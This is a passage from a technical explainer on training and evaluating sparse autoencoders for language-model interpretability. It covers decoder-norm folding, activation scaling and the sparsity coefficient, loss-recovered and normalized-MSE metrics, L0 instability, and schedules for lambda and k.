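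The same problem affects steering, where researchers set a latent to a chosen value to change the language model's behavior. Setting A to 10 adds a vector of length 50 before folding and one of length 10 afterwards. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* warns that interventions with a coefficient of one may differ in size between two dictionaries, and recommends recording the decoder norms when comparing them.

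Anthropic's formulas are for a ReLU and need changes for other activation functions. In a JumpReLU SAE, the threshold must be scaled by the same factor as the encoder, or the latent will fire on different inputs. In a TopK SAE, folding can change the output even when done correctly, because only the $k$ largest activations are kept and folding can change their ranking. With $k = 1$, the SAE in the example keeps B before folding and A after it.

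### The new penalty in gated SAEs

Google DeepMind tested the norm-weighted penalty on a different architecture, the gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues had introduced in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. A gated SAE computes separately whether a latent is on and how large its value is. The penalty applies only to the on-off computation. An auxiliary term trains that computation by using a frozen copy of the decoder to reconstruct the input from its output. The original version used unit-length decoder columns and resampling.

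In the DeepMind team's first comparisons, the new penalty performed slightly worse than the original when both versions used Anthropic's transposed initialization and gradual increase in $\lambda$. The team thought a simpler training loop might be worth the small drop in performance. *Jumping Ahead* tested both versions more fully, on SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Gemma 2 9B, and found that they had a similar trade-off between L0 and the language model's performance. The new version needed no resampling, while the original had around 40% of its latents dead at layer 20 even with resampling.

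The two versions differed in more than the penalty. In the new version, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also started the columns at length 0.1 and let the auxiliary term update the decoder. If the decoder stayed frozen in that term but not in the penalty, the penalty would keep shortening the columns. The separate magnitude values could grow to compensate, so the shortening would not increase the main reconstruction error. But in the earlier gated SAE paper, they had found that letting the auxiliary term update the decoder reduced performance under the original loss, so the new penalty may have had to make up for that reduction.

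These results are consistent with Anthropic's, which concern ReLU SAEs and the training loss. They suggest that, once an SAE has the other April changes, the new penalty mainly simplifies training and keeps more latents alive, with little or no improvement in the trade-off.

### Decoder norms in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs

TopK and JumpReLU, which have largely replaced the plain ReLU, don't need a norm constraint to stop rescaling from lowering the sparsity penalty. TopK has no sparsity penalty, and the JumpReLU SAEs in *Jumping Ahead* use a penalty on the number of active latents, which rescaling doesn't change. Most trainers have still kept the decoder columns at unit length.

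For TopK, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* calls the normalization optional but uses it in all its TopK experiments, because it slightly lowered the error in a test on GPT-2 Small with about 130,000 latents and $k = 32$. This may be because, with unit-length columns, the $k$ largest values are also the $k$ largest contributions. If the norms can vary, a latent with a large value and a short column can displace one that would have contributed more. The gradient correction probably matters less here than in a ReLU SAE, since without a sparsity penalty nothing steadily pushes the columns to grow.

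The same paper used two recipes for its ReLU baselines. The GPT-2 baselines had unit-length decoder columns and resampling, while the GPT-4 baselines had unconstrained decoder norms, the norm-weighted penalty and a gradual increase in the sparsity coefficient. TopK outperformed ReLU on both models, although OpenAI was less confident in the GPT-4 runs. Its advantage evidently does not depend on which recipe the baseline used.

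Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained their JumpReLU SAEs with unit-length decoder columns. They later found that dropping this constraint left the trade-off curves unchanged, though they had not fully explored the consequences. *Gemma Scope* kept the constraint and used Adam without the running average of gradients, so the gradient component parallel to each column could have distorted only the running average of squared gradients. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe for JumpReLU did not fix the norms, since its extra penalty on silent latents includes the decoder norm as a factor, which would have no effect if every norm were one.

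In 2026, Costa and Tolooshams still used unit-length columns, with both the gradient correction and the reset, for TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which picks the largest values across a whole batch) and Matryoshka SAEs (which train nested groups of latents to reconstruct the input on their own). A downloaded SAE may therefore have unit-length columns because its trainer enforced them or because someone folded it afterwards, or it may not have them. Computing the column lengths takes one line of code and shows whether its latent values are comparable.

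## Activation scale and the comparison of reported metrics

Even if two SAEs have unit-length decoder columns, their latent values are comparable only if their input activations are the same size. Activation size also changes how strongly the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ acts, so a value copied from a paper can give a very different SAE at another layer. Several reported scores depend on similar conventions.

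### How scale changes the effect of $\lambda$

Suppose a researcher multiplies every activation vector by a constant $c$. An SAE can follow the change exactly by multiplying its biases by $c$ and keeping its weights. The same latents then fire, and the latent values and the reconstruction all grow by a factor of $c$. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_c = c^2\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + c\,\lambda\sum_i f_i = c^2\Big(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\sum_i f_i\Big).$$

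The factor $c^2$ outside the brackets does not change which SAE has the lowest loss, so training on the enlarged activations with $\lambda$ has the same best solution as training on the original ones with $\lambda/c$.

Two layers might have activations that differ only in scale, with mean norms of 10 and 100. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, an SAE on the first layer might have a squared error of 10 and latent values that sum to 20, so the error and the penalty each add 10 to the loss. With the same $\lambda$, the same SAE scaled up for the second layer has a squared error of 1,000 and a penalty of 100. $\lambda$ would have to be 5 to make the two terms equal again.

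Activating a latent lowers the loss only if the component of the remaining error along its unit-length decoder direction exceeds $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$, this cutoff is 1, which is 10% of the activation norm at the first layer and 1% at the second. The autoencoder would therefore drop a feature that makes up 5% of the activation at the first layer but keep it at the second.

The forum post *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* reports results for SAEs trained on the MLP outputs of every layer of GPT-2 Small with the same L1 coefficient. The sparsity loss and L0 differed widely between layers. The size of the latent values rose roughly with the mean norm of the input, though a straight line fitted the data poorly. Layers also differ in what they represent, so this comparison cannot show how much of the variation comes from scale alone.

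A penalty on the number of active latents is even more sensitive to scale, because that number does not grow with $c$. The coefficient acts $c^2$ times more weakly, or 100 times in the example. *Gemma Scope* uses such a penalty on activations whose raw norms vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. The bandwidth setting in its JumpReLU training, which controls how the thresholds receive gradients, also depends on scale.

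TopK SAEs have no sparsity coefficient to rebalance when the activation scale changes. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 of them for *Llama Scope*, covering every layer and sublayer of Llama-3.1-8B, and $k$ limits the number of active latents in the same way at each one. Scale can still affect the optimizer. In theory, the learning rate for the bias $b_d$ should grow with the norm of the data, but *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that an extremely wide range of learning rates for $b_d$ made little difference.

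### Sums and averages

Bricken and colleagues print a summed squared error but trained with an averaged one. For an activation with $n$ entries, the two forms are related by

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + n\lambda\sum_i f_i\Big).$$

One of their SAEs had an L1 coefficient of 0.004. With a summed error, the equivalent coefficient is 512 × 0.004, or about 2.05. Someone who implemented the printed formula with 0.004 would set the cutoff for a latent at 0.002 instead of about 1, and the penalty would have almost no effect.

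To compare coefficients between papers, one has to correct for the averaging and for the mean norm $R$ of the activations:

$$\lambda_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\lambda}{R} \;\text{ (summed error)}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{rel}} = \frac{n\lambda}{R} \;\text{ (averaged error)}.$$

In April 2024, Anthropic suggested a default $\lambda$ of 5, with a summed error and activations scaled to a mean norm of $\sqrt{n}$. Although 5 is 1,250 times the 2023 coefficient of 0.004, the new penalty is not necessarily stronger. For activations with 512 entries, the new $\lambda_{\text{rel}}$ is 5/22.6, or 0.22, and the 2023 value is 2.05/$R$, where $R$ is the mean norm of the 2023 activations. The old penalty was almost twice as strong as the new default if $R$ was 5, but less than half as strong if $R$ was 20. The 2023 paper states no scaling and no mean norm, so readers cannot tell from the text which penalty was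 stronger.

The same ambiguity can arise in the penalty. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) averages the latent values over 8,192 latents and sets $\lambda$ to 0.01. If the penalty summed the values instead, the equivalent $\lambda$ would be about 0.0000012.

Anthropic scales activations to a mean norm of $\sqrt{n}$, which is meant to make $\lambda$ comparable across model sizes. This keeps the typical size of one entry constant, while the length of the whole vector grows with $n$. With $\lambda$ = 5, the cutoff for a latent is 2.5, which is 11% of the mean norm when $n$ is 512 and 4% when $n$ is 4,096. The choice makes sense if larger models have more features active at once, each making up a smaller part of the vector. Even so, the same $\lambda$ gave L0 values from 33 to 70 at the sites Anthropic tested.

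### Normalization conventions

Most later recipes rescale the activations before training. Some apply the same transformation to the whole dataset. *Gemma Scope* multiplies all activations by a constant so that their mean squared norm is 1, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* rescales them using the mean and standard deviation of a sample.

Other papers rescale each token's activation vector separately. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry, then scales the vector to length one. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which trains a single SAE on activations from many layers, subtracts the same average and divides by the standard deviation of the entries. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) scales the vector to length $\sqrt{n}$ without subtracting the average.

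| Convention | Source | Lost to the SAE | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Bricken and colleagues | Nothing | Not needed |
| One constant, mean norm $\sqrt{n}$ | Anthropic, April 2024 | Nothing | Divide the output by the constant |
| One constant, mean squared norm 1 | *Gemma Scope* | Nothing | Already built into the released weights |
| Mean and standard deviation of a sample | *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | Nothing | Built into the weights after training |
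| Per token: subtract average, length 1 | *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* | Average and length | Restore both from the original token |
| Per token: length $\sqrt{n}$ | *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* | Length | Multiply the output by the original length over $\sqrt{n}$ |
| Per token: subtract average, divide by standard deviation | *ScopeSAE* | Average and standard deviation | Restore both from stored values |

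If an SAE is trained on activations multiplied by a single constant $s$, dividing its biases by $s$ after training lets it work on raw activations, and its latent values become $s$ times smaller. A JumpReLU SAE also needs its thresholds divided by $s$. *Gemma Scope* rescales its SAEs after training so that users can feed in raw activations. It also folds the input bias into the encoder by replacing $b_e$ with $b_e - W_e b_d$.

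Running a sparse autoencoder on raw activations without rescaling its biases can keep latents from activating. Suppose raw activations have a norm of 10 and 4,096 entries, so that Anthropic's convention multiplies them by √4,096/10 = 6.4. If a latent has a bias of −2 and a dot product of 1 with some raw activation, its value is 6.4 − 2 = 4.4 on the scaled activation, but 1 − 2 = −1 on the raw one, so it stays off. Dividing the bias by 6.4 gives a raw value of about 0.69, which is the scaled value of 4.4 divided by 6.4.

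A fixed change to the weights cannot undo per-token scaling, because the original length varies from token to token. The user has to measure the length of each original activation and use it to rescale the decoded output. A score measured after this step partly reflects information that never passed through the latents.

An activation's norm may matter little for most tokens. *Size Doesn't Matter* swapped the directions of activations between random pairs of tokens, and this changed the language model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their norms. OpenAI also had a reason to discard both the norm and the average, because GPT-2's layers normalize the residual stream before they use it. The case for subtracting the average is weaker in models such as Gemma 2, whose RMSNorm rescales a vector without centering it.

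In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream of a passage's first token has more than ten times the norm of other tokens' at most layers, apparently because attention heads attend to the first token when no other token is relevant. In a passage of 64 tokens, the length OpenAI used, a first token with ten times the norm of the others accounts for 61% of the total squared norm. Without per-token scaling, a squared-error loss puts much of its weight on this position. OpenAI believes that reducing this weight is one of the main effects of its normalization. *Gemma Scope* instead leaves out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text.

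In BatchTopK SAEs, long activations can also take up more than their share of the batch's active latents, because they produce large latent values whatever their direction. Per-token scaling prevents this.

*ScopeSAE* also divides each token's loss by the squared norm of its input to make the loss independent of scale. The standardization has already done this by giving every input a squared norm of almost exactly $n$, so the division only turns a sum over entries into an average.

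### Loss recovered and its baseline

Against the usual baseline of zeros, the formula for loss recovered is

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

Google DeepMind reports results for an SAE on the residual stream of GPT-2 XL, with 131,072 latents and an L0 of about 60. Replacing the activations with the SAE's output raised the language model's loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while replacing them with zeros raised it above 10. The SAE therefore increased the loss by 0.18, compared with more than 7.12 for zeros, which means it recovered about 97.5% of the loss added by zeroing. The team did not consider it a particularly good SAE, since most of its latents were dead.

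OpenAI's SAE with 16 million latents scored 98.2% on GPT-4 by the same measure. But when the SAE's output replaced the activations, GPT-4 performed only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The percentage can be high even for a poor reconstruction, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly. The comparison with compute is much easier to interpret, but calculating it requires knowing how loss falls with compute for that family of models, which few outside researchers know.

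The baseline also makes scores from different sites hard to compare. In a deep model, removing one MLP layer usually does little harm, whereas removing the whole residual stream at some layer is extremely destructive. Suppose two SAEs each raise the loss by 0.05. If zeroing the first site raises it by 0.1 and zeroing the second raises it by 7, the first SAE recovers 50% and the second 99.3%. Google DeepMind therefore prefers to plot the rise in loss itself for deep models and residual streams, although this measure doesn't account for how important the site is. *Gemma Scope* also uses the rise in loss as its main measure. The rise was consistently higher for residual-stream SAEs than for those on MLP and attention outputs, even though their relative reconstruction errors were similar.

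Bricken and colleagues had warned about the baseline in 2023. Their main SAE recovered 79% of the loss, and the one with a coefficient of 0.004 recovered 94.5%. In their appendix, they describe such percentages as overestimates because a model without its MLP may be an unusually bad point of comparison. In informal experiments, they reached similarly high percentages by training a new language model with a small MLP.

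A score against zeros can be converted to the stricter baseline of the average activation. If the average recovers a share $M$ of the loss and the SAE recovers $R$, the new score is

$$\frac{R - M}{1 - M}.$$

If the score is rescaled so that the average activation counts as 0%, Nanda's 92% for the SAE becomes 89%, because the average activation alone scored 25%. At a site where the average alone recovered 80%, the same rescaling would lower a score of 97.5% to 87.5%.

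Scores based on average prediction loss are not equivalent to the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE, though commenters on *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* disagreed about this. For example, if two next tokens are equally common in real text and the SAE changes the model's probabilities from 60% and 40% to 40% and 60%, the average prediction loss stays the same, because one token's loss rises as much as the other's falls. The KL divergence, which is zero only when the predictions are unchanged, is 0.08. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* considers both measures.

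### Variants of normalized MSE

Normalized MSE divides the squared error by the error of a constant guess. This cancels the factor $c^2$, so a single scaling constant cannot change the metric, although other choices can.

One choice that affects normalized error is the constant prediction used as the baseline. Suppose the mean activation has a length of 3, the average squared distance from it is 1, and the SAE leaves an average squared error of 0.5. If the baseline predicts the mean, its error is 1 and the normalized error is 0.5. If it predicts zero, its error is 3² + 1 = 10 and the normalized error falls to 0.05. *Gemma Scope* and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* both use the mean. Anthropic's April 2024 post reports normalized MSE but does not define it.

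The order of averaging also affects the reported error. Suppose a passage has 64 tokens, the first with a squared norm of 10,000 and the rest with 100 each, and the mean activation is zero for simplicity. If the SAE's squared error is 1% of the squared norm on the first token and 30% on every other token, the total error divided by the total squared norm is 12%. Averaging the 64 percentages gives almost 30%.

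The reported error also depends on whether it is measured before or after undoing the normalization. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* compares SAEs trained on an ordinary model and on an adversarially trained one. The final training loss, measured on rescaled activations, averages about 0.088 for the ordinary model and 0.078 for the adversarially trained one, a difference of 12%. In the original units, the mean squared errors are 1.160 and 1.129, a difference of less than 3%. Part of the discrepancy may come from comparing a training loss with a later evaluation, but rescaling also gives more weight to activation vectors with small norms.

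The most extreme case involves a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which a few entries of the residual stream take enormous values on certain tokens. In the middle layers, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction, the first principal component. Let $w_1$ be that share. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), another name for normalized MSE, then splits into two parts:

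$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so it adds almost nothing to the total fraction of variance left unexplained. That total therefore understates the unexplained fraction in all other directions by a factor of about $1/(1-w_1)$, where $w_1$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance. Delisle and Tan found this approximation accurate to within 0.2% on every model they measured. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

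Dropping the first position of each passage lowered the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so it is not a general solution. Published SAEs have the problem to different degrees. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the reported total. In some other collections, normalization makes the gap between these two figures much smaller.

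The training loss has the same imbalance as the score. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error in the other directions fell by 33.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% on the other models they tested.

### Why L0 is unstable

Reconstruction scores mean little without L0, since an SAE can almost always reconstruct better by using more latents. In Anthropic's April 2024 runs on the residual stream of a four-layer model, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut L0 from 82 to 9 and loss recovered from 96% to 84%. One commenter on *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* objected to comparing two methods whose L0 differed by up to a factor of two, because in their experience a gap that large greatly changes reconstruction scores.

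But L0 can also change when almost nothing else does. Anthropic saw cases where training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the sum of latent values by less than 1%, while L0 fell by 30%. This can happen because L0 counts a barely active latent the same as a strongly active one. Suppose 40 latents with perpendicular directions are active, 28 with a value of 1 and 12 with a value of 0.01. Switching off the 12 weak ones lowers L0 by 30%, but the sum of latent values only falls from 28.12 to 28, and the squared error changes by about 0.001. Google DeepMind also observed that SAEs often have many small latent values that add to L0 and do little for the reconstruction.

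A shift like this can look like a real improvement on a plot of error against L0. For an MLP in Anthropic's four-layer model, normalized MSE was 0.125 at an L0 of 70 and 0.185 at an L0 of 26. Interpolating between the two on a logarithmic scale gives about 0.147 at an L0 of 49. An SAE that went from an L0 of 70 to 49 only by losing weak latents would keep its error of 0.125, which is 15% below the interpolated value.

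Anthropic judges changes to its recipe mainly by the training loss and looks for a consistent drop of at least 1% across several values of $\lambda$, model sizes and sites. This works within one team, but losses at different values of $\lambda$ are not comparable, and a paper with another architecture may not have a $\lambda$ at all. Researchers can instead compare finished SAEs at the same L0 by keeping only the $k$ largest latents of each at test time, as Google DeepMind did in one experiment.

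### What a paper has to state

Readers can convert a sparsity coefficient to another paper's units only if they know the number of entries in an activation, the mean norm after any rescaling, and whether each loss term is a sum or an average. For normalized MSE, they need the formula, the units and which tokens were excluded. For models with massive activations, they also need the error outside the dominant direction. *Gemma Scope* specifies its evaluation set as 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with special tokens excluded.

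Papers that report loss recovered should also give the model's original loss, its loss with the SAE's reconstruction inserted, and its losses with the activations replaced by zeros and by their average. Readers can then calculate loss recovered against either baseline, or the plain increase in loss. L0 is best reported for several SAEs along a curve, together with a count that excludes very weakly active latents.

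## Choosing and scheduling the sparsity coefficient

Converting $\lambda$ to common units makes two papers comparable, but it does not show which value to use. Comparing training losses does not show this either, because the loss depends on $\lambda$. Suppose SAE A has a squared error of 10 and latent values that sum to 30, while SAE B has an error of 30 and a sum of 12. Their losses are 40 and 42 with $\lambda = 1$, but 70 and 54 with $\lambda = 2$, so the ranking reverses although neither SAE has changed. The coefficient sets the weight of latent activity relative to reconstruction error, and the loss can rank SAEs only after someone has chosen that weight.

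In April 2024, Anthropic chose the coefficients that gave the most useful features for later analysis, but did not explain how it judged usefulness. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which adds a sparsity penalty to TopK SAEs, considers only coefficients $\lambda$ that leave reconstruction no worse than without the penalty. For each setup, it picks the one with the highest score for monosemanticity (how far each latent responds to a single concept).

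Researchers who want a particular L0 usually have to search for the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ that produces it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained standard SAEs with six L1 coefficients between 0.012 and 0.06 to cover L0 values from 50 to 820. *SynthSAEBench* automates the search because the relation between $\lambda$ and L0 is nonlinear and differs between models. Its controller tracks a running average of L0 and adjusts a multiplier on $\lambda$ during training until L0 reaches the target.

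### Shrinkage

An L1 penalty also makes the latent values too small. Suppose the activation is the single number 2, one latent reconstructs it, and $\lambda = 1$. The loss is

$$(2 - f)^2 + f .$$

Its slope, $-2(2-f) + 1$, is zero at $f = 1.5$. The loss there is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, compared with 2 for the exact answer, $f = 2$. For a latent with a unit-length direction and a correct value of $a$, the best value under the penalty is

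$$f = \max\left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\right).$$

Every active latent therefore loses $\lambda/2$, however strong it is. With $\lambda = 1$, a value of 20 falls to 19.5 and a value of 0.6 falls to 0.1. If 40 latents with perpendicular directions are active, shrinkage alone adds 40 × 0.25 = 10 to the squared error. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) traces the effect to the Lasso, a regression method with the same penalty, and warns that L1 SAEs systematically understate how strongly a feature is present. The norm-weighted penalty causes the same shrinkage because it is equivalent to the plain penalty with unit-length columns.

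A smaller $\lambda$ reduces shrinkage but raises L0, because the same coefficient affects both how many latents fire and how much their activations shrink. In February 2024, Anthropic thought shrinkage partly explained why its SAEs recovered less of the MLP loss than it had hoped. It welcomed Wright and Sharkey's proposal to fine-tune some of an SAE's parameters after training, without the sparsity penalty. Two months later, Anthropic's recipe still had no fine-tuning step, and the team listed shrinkage as something to improve.

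### The tanh penalty

Anthropic had also tried to remove shrinkage at its source, by replacing each latent's L1 term with

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(B f).$$

Near zero, this penalty has slope $A$, the same as an L1 penalty with $\lambda = A$, so it discourages marginal latents just as much. For large values it levels off at $A/B$, so shrinking a strongly active latent barely reduces the penalty. In the example above, with $A = 1$ and $B = 2$, the best value is 1.999 instead of 1.5.

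SAEs trained this way recovered more loss at a given L0, often by a wide margin, but their features were much harder to interpret. The team traced the problem to latents that fired too often. These SAEs had many more such latents than SAEs trained with L1, and the most frequent fired on over 10% of tokens. Neither varying $A$ and $B$ over a wide range nor making several small changes to the architecture fixed this.

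L1 may keep latents from activating often by penalizing strong activations, which tanh barely does. In the simplest version of this explanation, only the total downward gradient matters, so a large enough tanh penalty should have eliminated the frequent latents, but it did not. Anthropic set the tanh penalty aside because it no longer seemed promising.

In January 2025 the tanh penalty came back. Anthropic's recipe for JumpReLU SAEs uses

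$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, f_i \lVert d_i \rVert\big), \qquad c = 4,$$

which is the February penalty with $B = 4$ and $A = 4\lambda$, applied to the length of each latent's contribution. The post points out that this differs from the penalty in *Jumping Ahead* but gives no reason for the choice, and it does not mention the frequent latents. JumpReLU may have made the difference, since each latent's threshold removes its weak activations, but Anthropic published no comparison that would show it.

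With $c = 4$, a contribution of length 0.5 already incurs 96% of the maximum penalty. Activations in this recipe have a mean norm of $\sqrt{n}$, or 64 for a model with 4,096 dimensions, so nearly every contribution large enough to matter incurs the full $\lambda$. The total penalty is then close to $\lambda$ times the number of active latents. At $\lambda = 20$, activating a latent whose direction is perpendicular to the others lowers the total loss if it contributes a vector longer than about 4.5, because that reduces the squared error by more than 20.

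The constant $c$ also needs tuning. One person who had trained transcoders on Qwen 3 reported, in a comment on the forum post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, that $c$ was harder to calibrate after a change to the penalty widened the range of decoder norms. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) keeps $c = 4$ and a final $\lambda$ of 10, but gives Anthropic's extra penalty on silent latents ten times the recommended weight.

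### Raising λ during training

Anthropic's April 2024 recipe increases $\lambda$ linearly from zero to its final value, 5 by default, over the first 5% of training. The January 2025 recipe spreads the increase over the entire run. That post first gives the final value as "around 10" and later gives 20 as a reasonable default. A coefficient that rises linearly from 0 to 20 averages 10 over the run, which may be the source of the discrepancy, but Anthropic did not explain it.

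Raising $\lambda$ slowly should keep latents from being turned off before their decoder directions become useful. If $d_i$ has unit length, training increases an active latent's activation only when $2\,d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$ exceeds $\lambda$. Early in training, the error $x - \hat{x}$ is roughly the whole activation vector, which has a mean norm of $\sqrt{n}$. A random direction therefore typically has a dot product of about 1 with the error, regardless of model size. If $\lambda$ were 5 from the start, the penalty of 5 would exceed a typical latent's benefit of 2, and training would reduce the latent's activation. While $\lambda$ is below 2, the latent stays active and its decoder direction can still become useful. Under the April schedule, $\lambda$ reaches 2 after 2% of the run, or 4,000 of the default 200,000 steps.

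Anthropic did not test either schedule separately from the rest of its recipe. Some support comes from Zhuo and colleagues' finding that many latents die when L0 falls too quickly.

If $\lambda$ rises over the whole run, as in the January recipe, the SAE never trains at a constant penalty. The recipe also lowers the learning rate to zero over the last 20% of training, while $\lambda$ is still climbing from 80% to 100% of its final value. Because the updates shrink during this last rise, the SAE may end up nearer the solution for a slightly lower $\lambda$. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) mostly follows this recipe but raises $\lambda$ over only 100 million tokens, to avoid changing the penalty through most of training.

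### Dictionaries trained at a higher L0

The best $\lambda$ for learning a dictionary may be lower than the one that gives the L0 a researcher wants to use. Google DeepMind tested this by separating the two jobs of an SAE. Lewis Smith kept the decoder directions of trained SAEs, discarded the encoders, and computed new latent values for each activation with a method called gradient pursuit:

1. Find the decoder direction with the largest dot product with the remaining error, and add that latent to the active set.
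2. Adjust the values of all latents in the set to reduce the error, and replace any negative value with zero.
3. Repeat as many times as the target L0.

The team calls this inference-time optimization. It lets researchers compare dictionaries at the same L0, whatever their L0 in training. Smith applied it to SAEs trained with different L1 coefficients on the MLP activations of a one-layer model. The dictionary from an SAE with an L0 of 99 recovered the most loss, even at low test-time L0, where it beat dictionaries trained to be that sparse. Results were similar at other sites and in larger models.

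Gradient pursuit is a stronger method than an SAE's encoder, so Smith checked the result by using the original encoder and keeping only its $k$ largest latent values. A dictionary trained with about 100 active latents still did better at an L0 of 20 than an SAE trained for that L0. Smith suggested training at a higher L0 than seems best for interpretability and reducing it afterwards.

The comparison measures loss recovered, which is only weak evidence about the features themselves. Smith inspected a few features by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability between the encoder's values and the recomputed ones. The two sets of values agreed closely when a feature was strongly present but hardly at all on weak activations. High L1 coefficients also cause other problems, such as dead latents, so a lower coefficient might produce a better dictionary for reasons unrelated to L0.

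### Replacing λ with k

In a TopK SAE, $k$ sets L0 directly, and no penalty shrinks the remaining activations. Researchers still have to choose $k$, and they cannot do so by minimizing reconstruction error, because it nearly always falls as $k$ grows.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* fits the error of its GPT-4 SAEs, for $n$ latents and small $k$, with the formula

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\, k^{0.26}\, n^{-0.017 - 0.042 \ln k} + e^{-1.32}\, k^{-0.085}.$$

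The second term is the error that would remain with unlimited width. It falls from about 0.20 at $k = 32$ to 0.18 at $k = 128$. Doubling the number of latents cuts the first term by 11% at $k = 32$ and by 14% at $k = 128$, so extra width also helps more at the higher $k$. The formula does not identify a best $k$.

Other measures change in different directions as $k$ increases. On GPT-2 Small, OpenAI trained simple classifiers on single latents for 61 tasks, such as detecting sentiment or language, and the classifiers' scores rose and then fell. At higher $k$, simple explanations based on token patterns fitted the latents less well, but removing a latent had a more concentrated effect on the model's output. At $k = 512$, close to the model's 768 dimensions, these trends broke down because many latents fired on a large share of tokens.

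At a low $k$, widening an SAE can also fail to reduce its error. In the SAEs from *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, adding latents did not measurably change the error at the lowest $k$ values, possibly because training never revived all the dead latents.

TopK also gives every input the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or a dense technical phrase. After training, He and colleagues relax this by switching to a threshold that lets $k$ latents fire on average. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict a suitable $k$ for each input. Without a limit, the predicted $k$ would rise as high as possible, so the loss includes a penalty when the average exceeds a target. The researcher still has to set the target, a maximum $k$, and the penalty's coefficient $\lambda$.

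### Lowering k during training

The counterpart of raising $\lambda$ is to start with a large $k$ and reduce it, often called annealing. The idea comes from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), which trained on images of handwritten digits. If $k is small from the start, a few hidden units each become active for a group of training examples in the first passes over the data. Training then keeps strengthening those units, while the others are never among the $k$ most active and so never change. A larger initial $k$ gives every unit a chance to learn.

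He et al. saw something similar on Llama-3.1-8B, where a fixed $k$ left some latents inactive until halfway through training. They report that annealing $k$ improved convergence and made latents activate more evenly throughout training. They used no auxiliary loss because dead latents were rarely a problem.

| Source | Setting | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2024 | $\lambda$ | 0 to 5 | First 5% of steps |
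| Anthropic, January 2025 | $\lambda$ | 0 to 10 or 20 | Whole run |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | $\lambda$ | 0 to various values | First 100 million of 1 billion tokens |
| *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* | $\lambda$ | 0 to various values | First 5,000 of about 244,000 steps |
| *k-Sparse Autoencoders* | $k$ | 100 to 15 | First half |
| He and colleagues | $k$ | 4,096 to 50 | First 10% of steps |

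*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trains a related network on the activations of two language models at once. It lowers $k$ from 1,000 to 200 over the first 5,000 steps and also uses an auxiliary loss for dead latents. But annealing can interfere with other remedies. Wang and colleagues found that starting latents in the directions the data occupies worked well for ordinary TopK SAEs but failed when they annealed $k$.

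### Training at the wrong L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE trained with a lower one learns the wrong features. They tested this on artificial data made from known, perpendicular features, using BatchTopK SAEs, which accept fractional L0 values. Most papers instead treat L0 as a free choice that trades sparsity against reconstruction.

Their smallest dataset has five features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature tends to appear with each of the other four. At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features. The researchers then started an SAE at this correct solution and trained it at an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each took on a component of the first. When the first feature tended to be absent in the presence of the others, these latents took on a negative component of it.

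A larger dataset has 50 features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained at an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. At 18, the SAE mixed some features but still learned many correctly, while at 5 every latent was wrong. The SAE trained at 5 still had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than an SAE with the true features and the same L0 limit (4.88), so comparing dictionaries by error at the same L0 would favor the wrong one.

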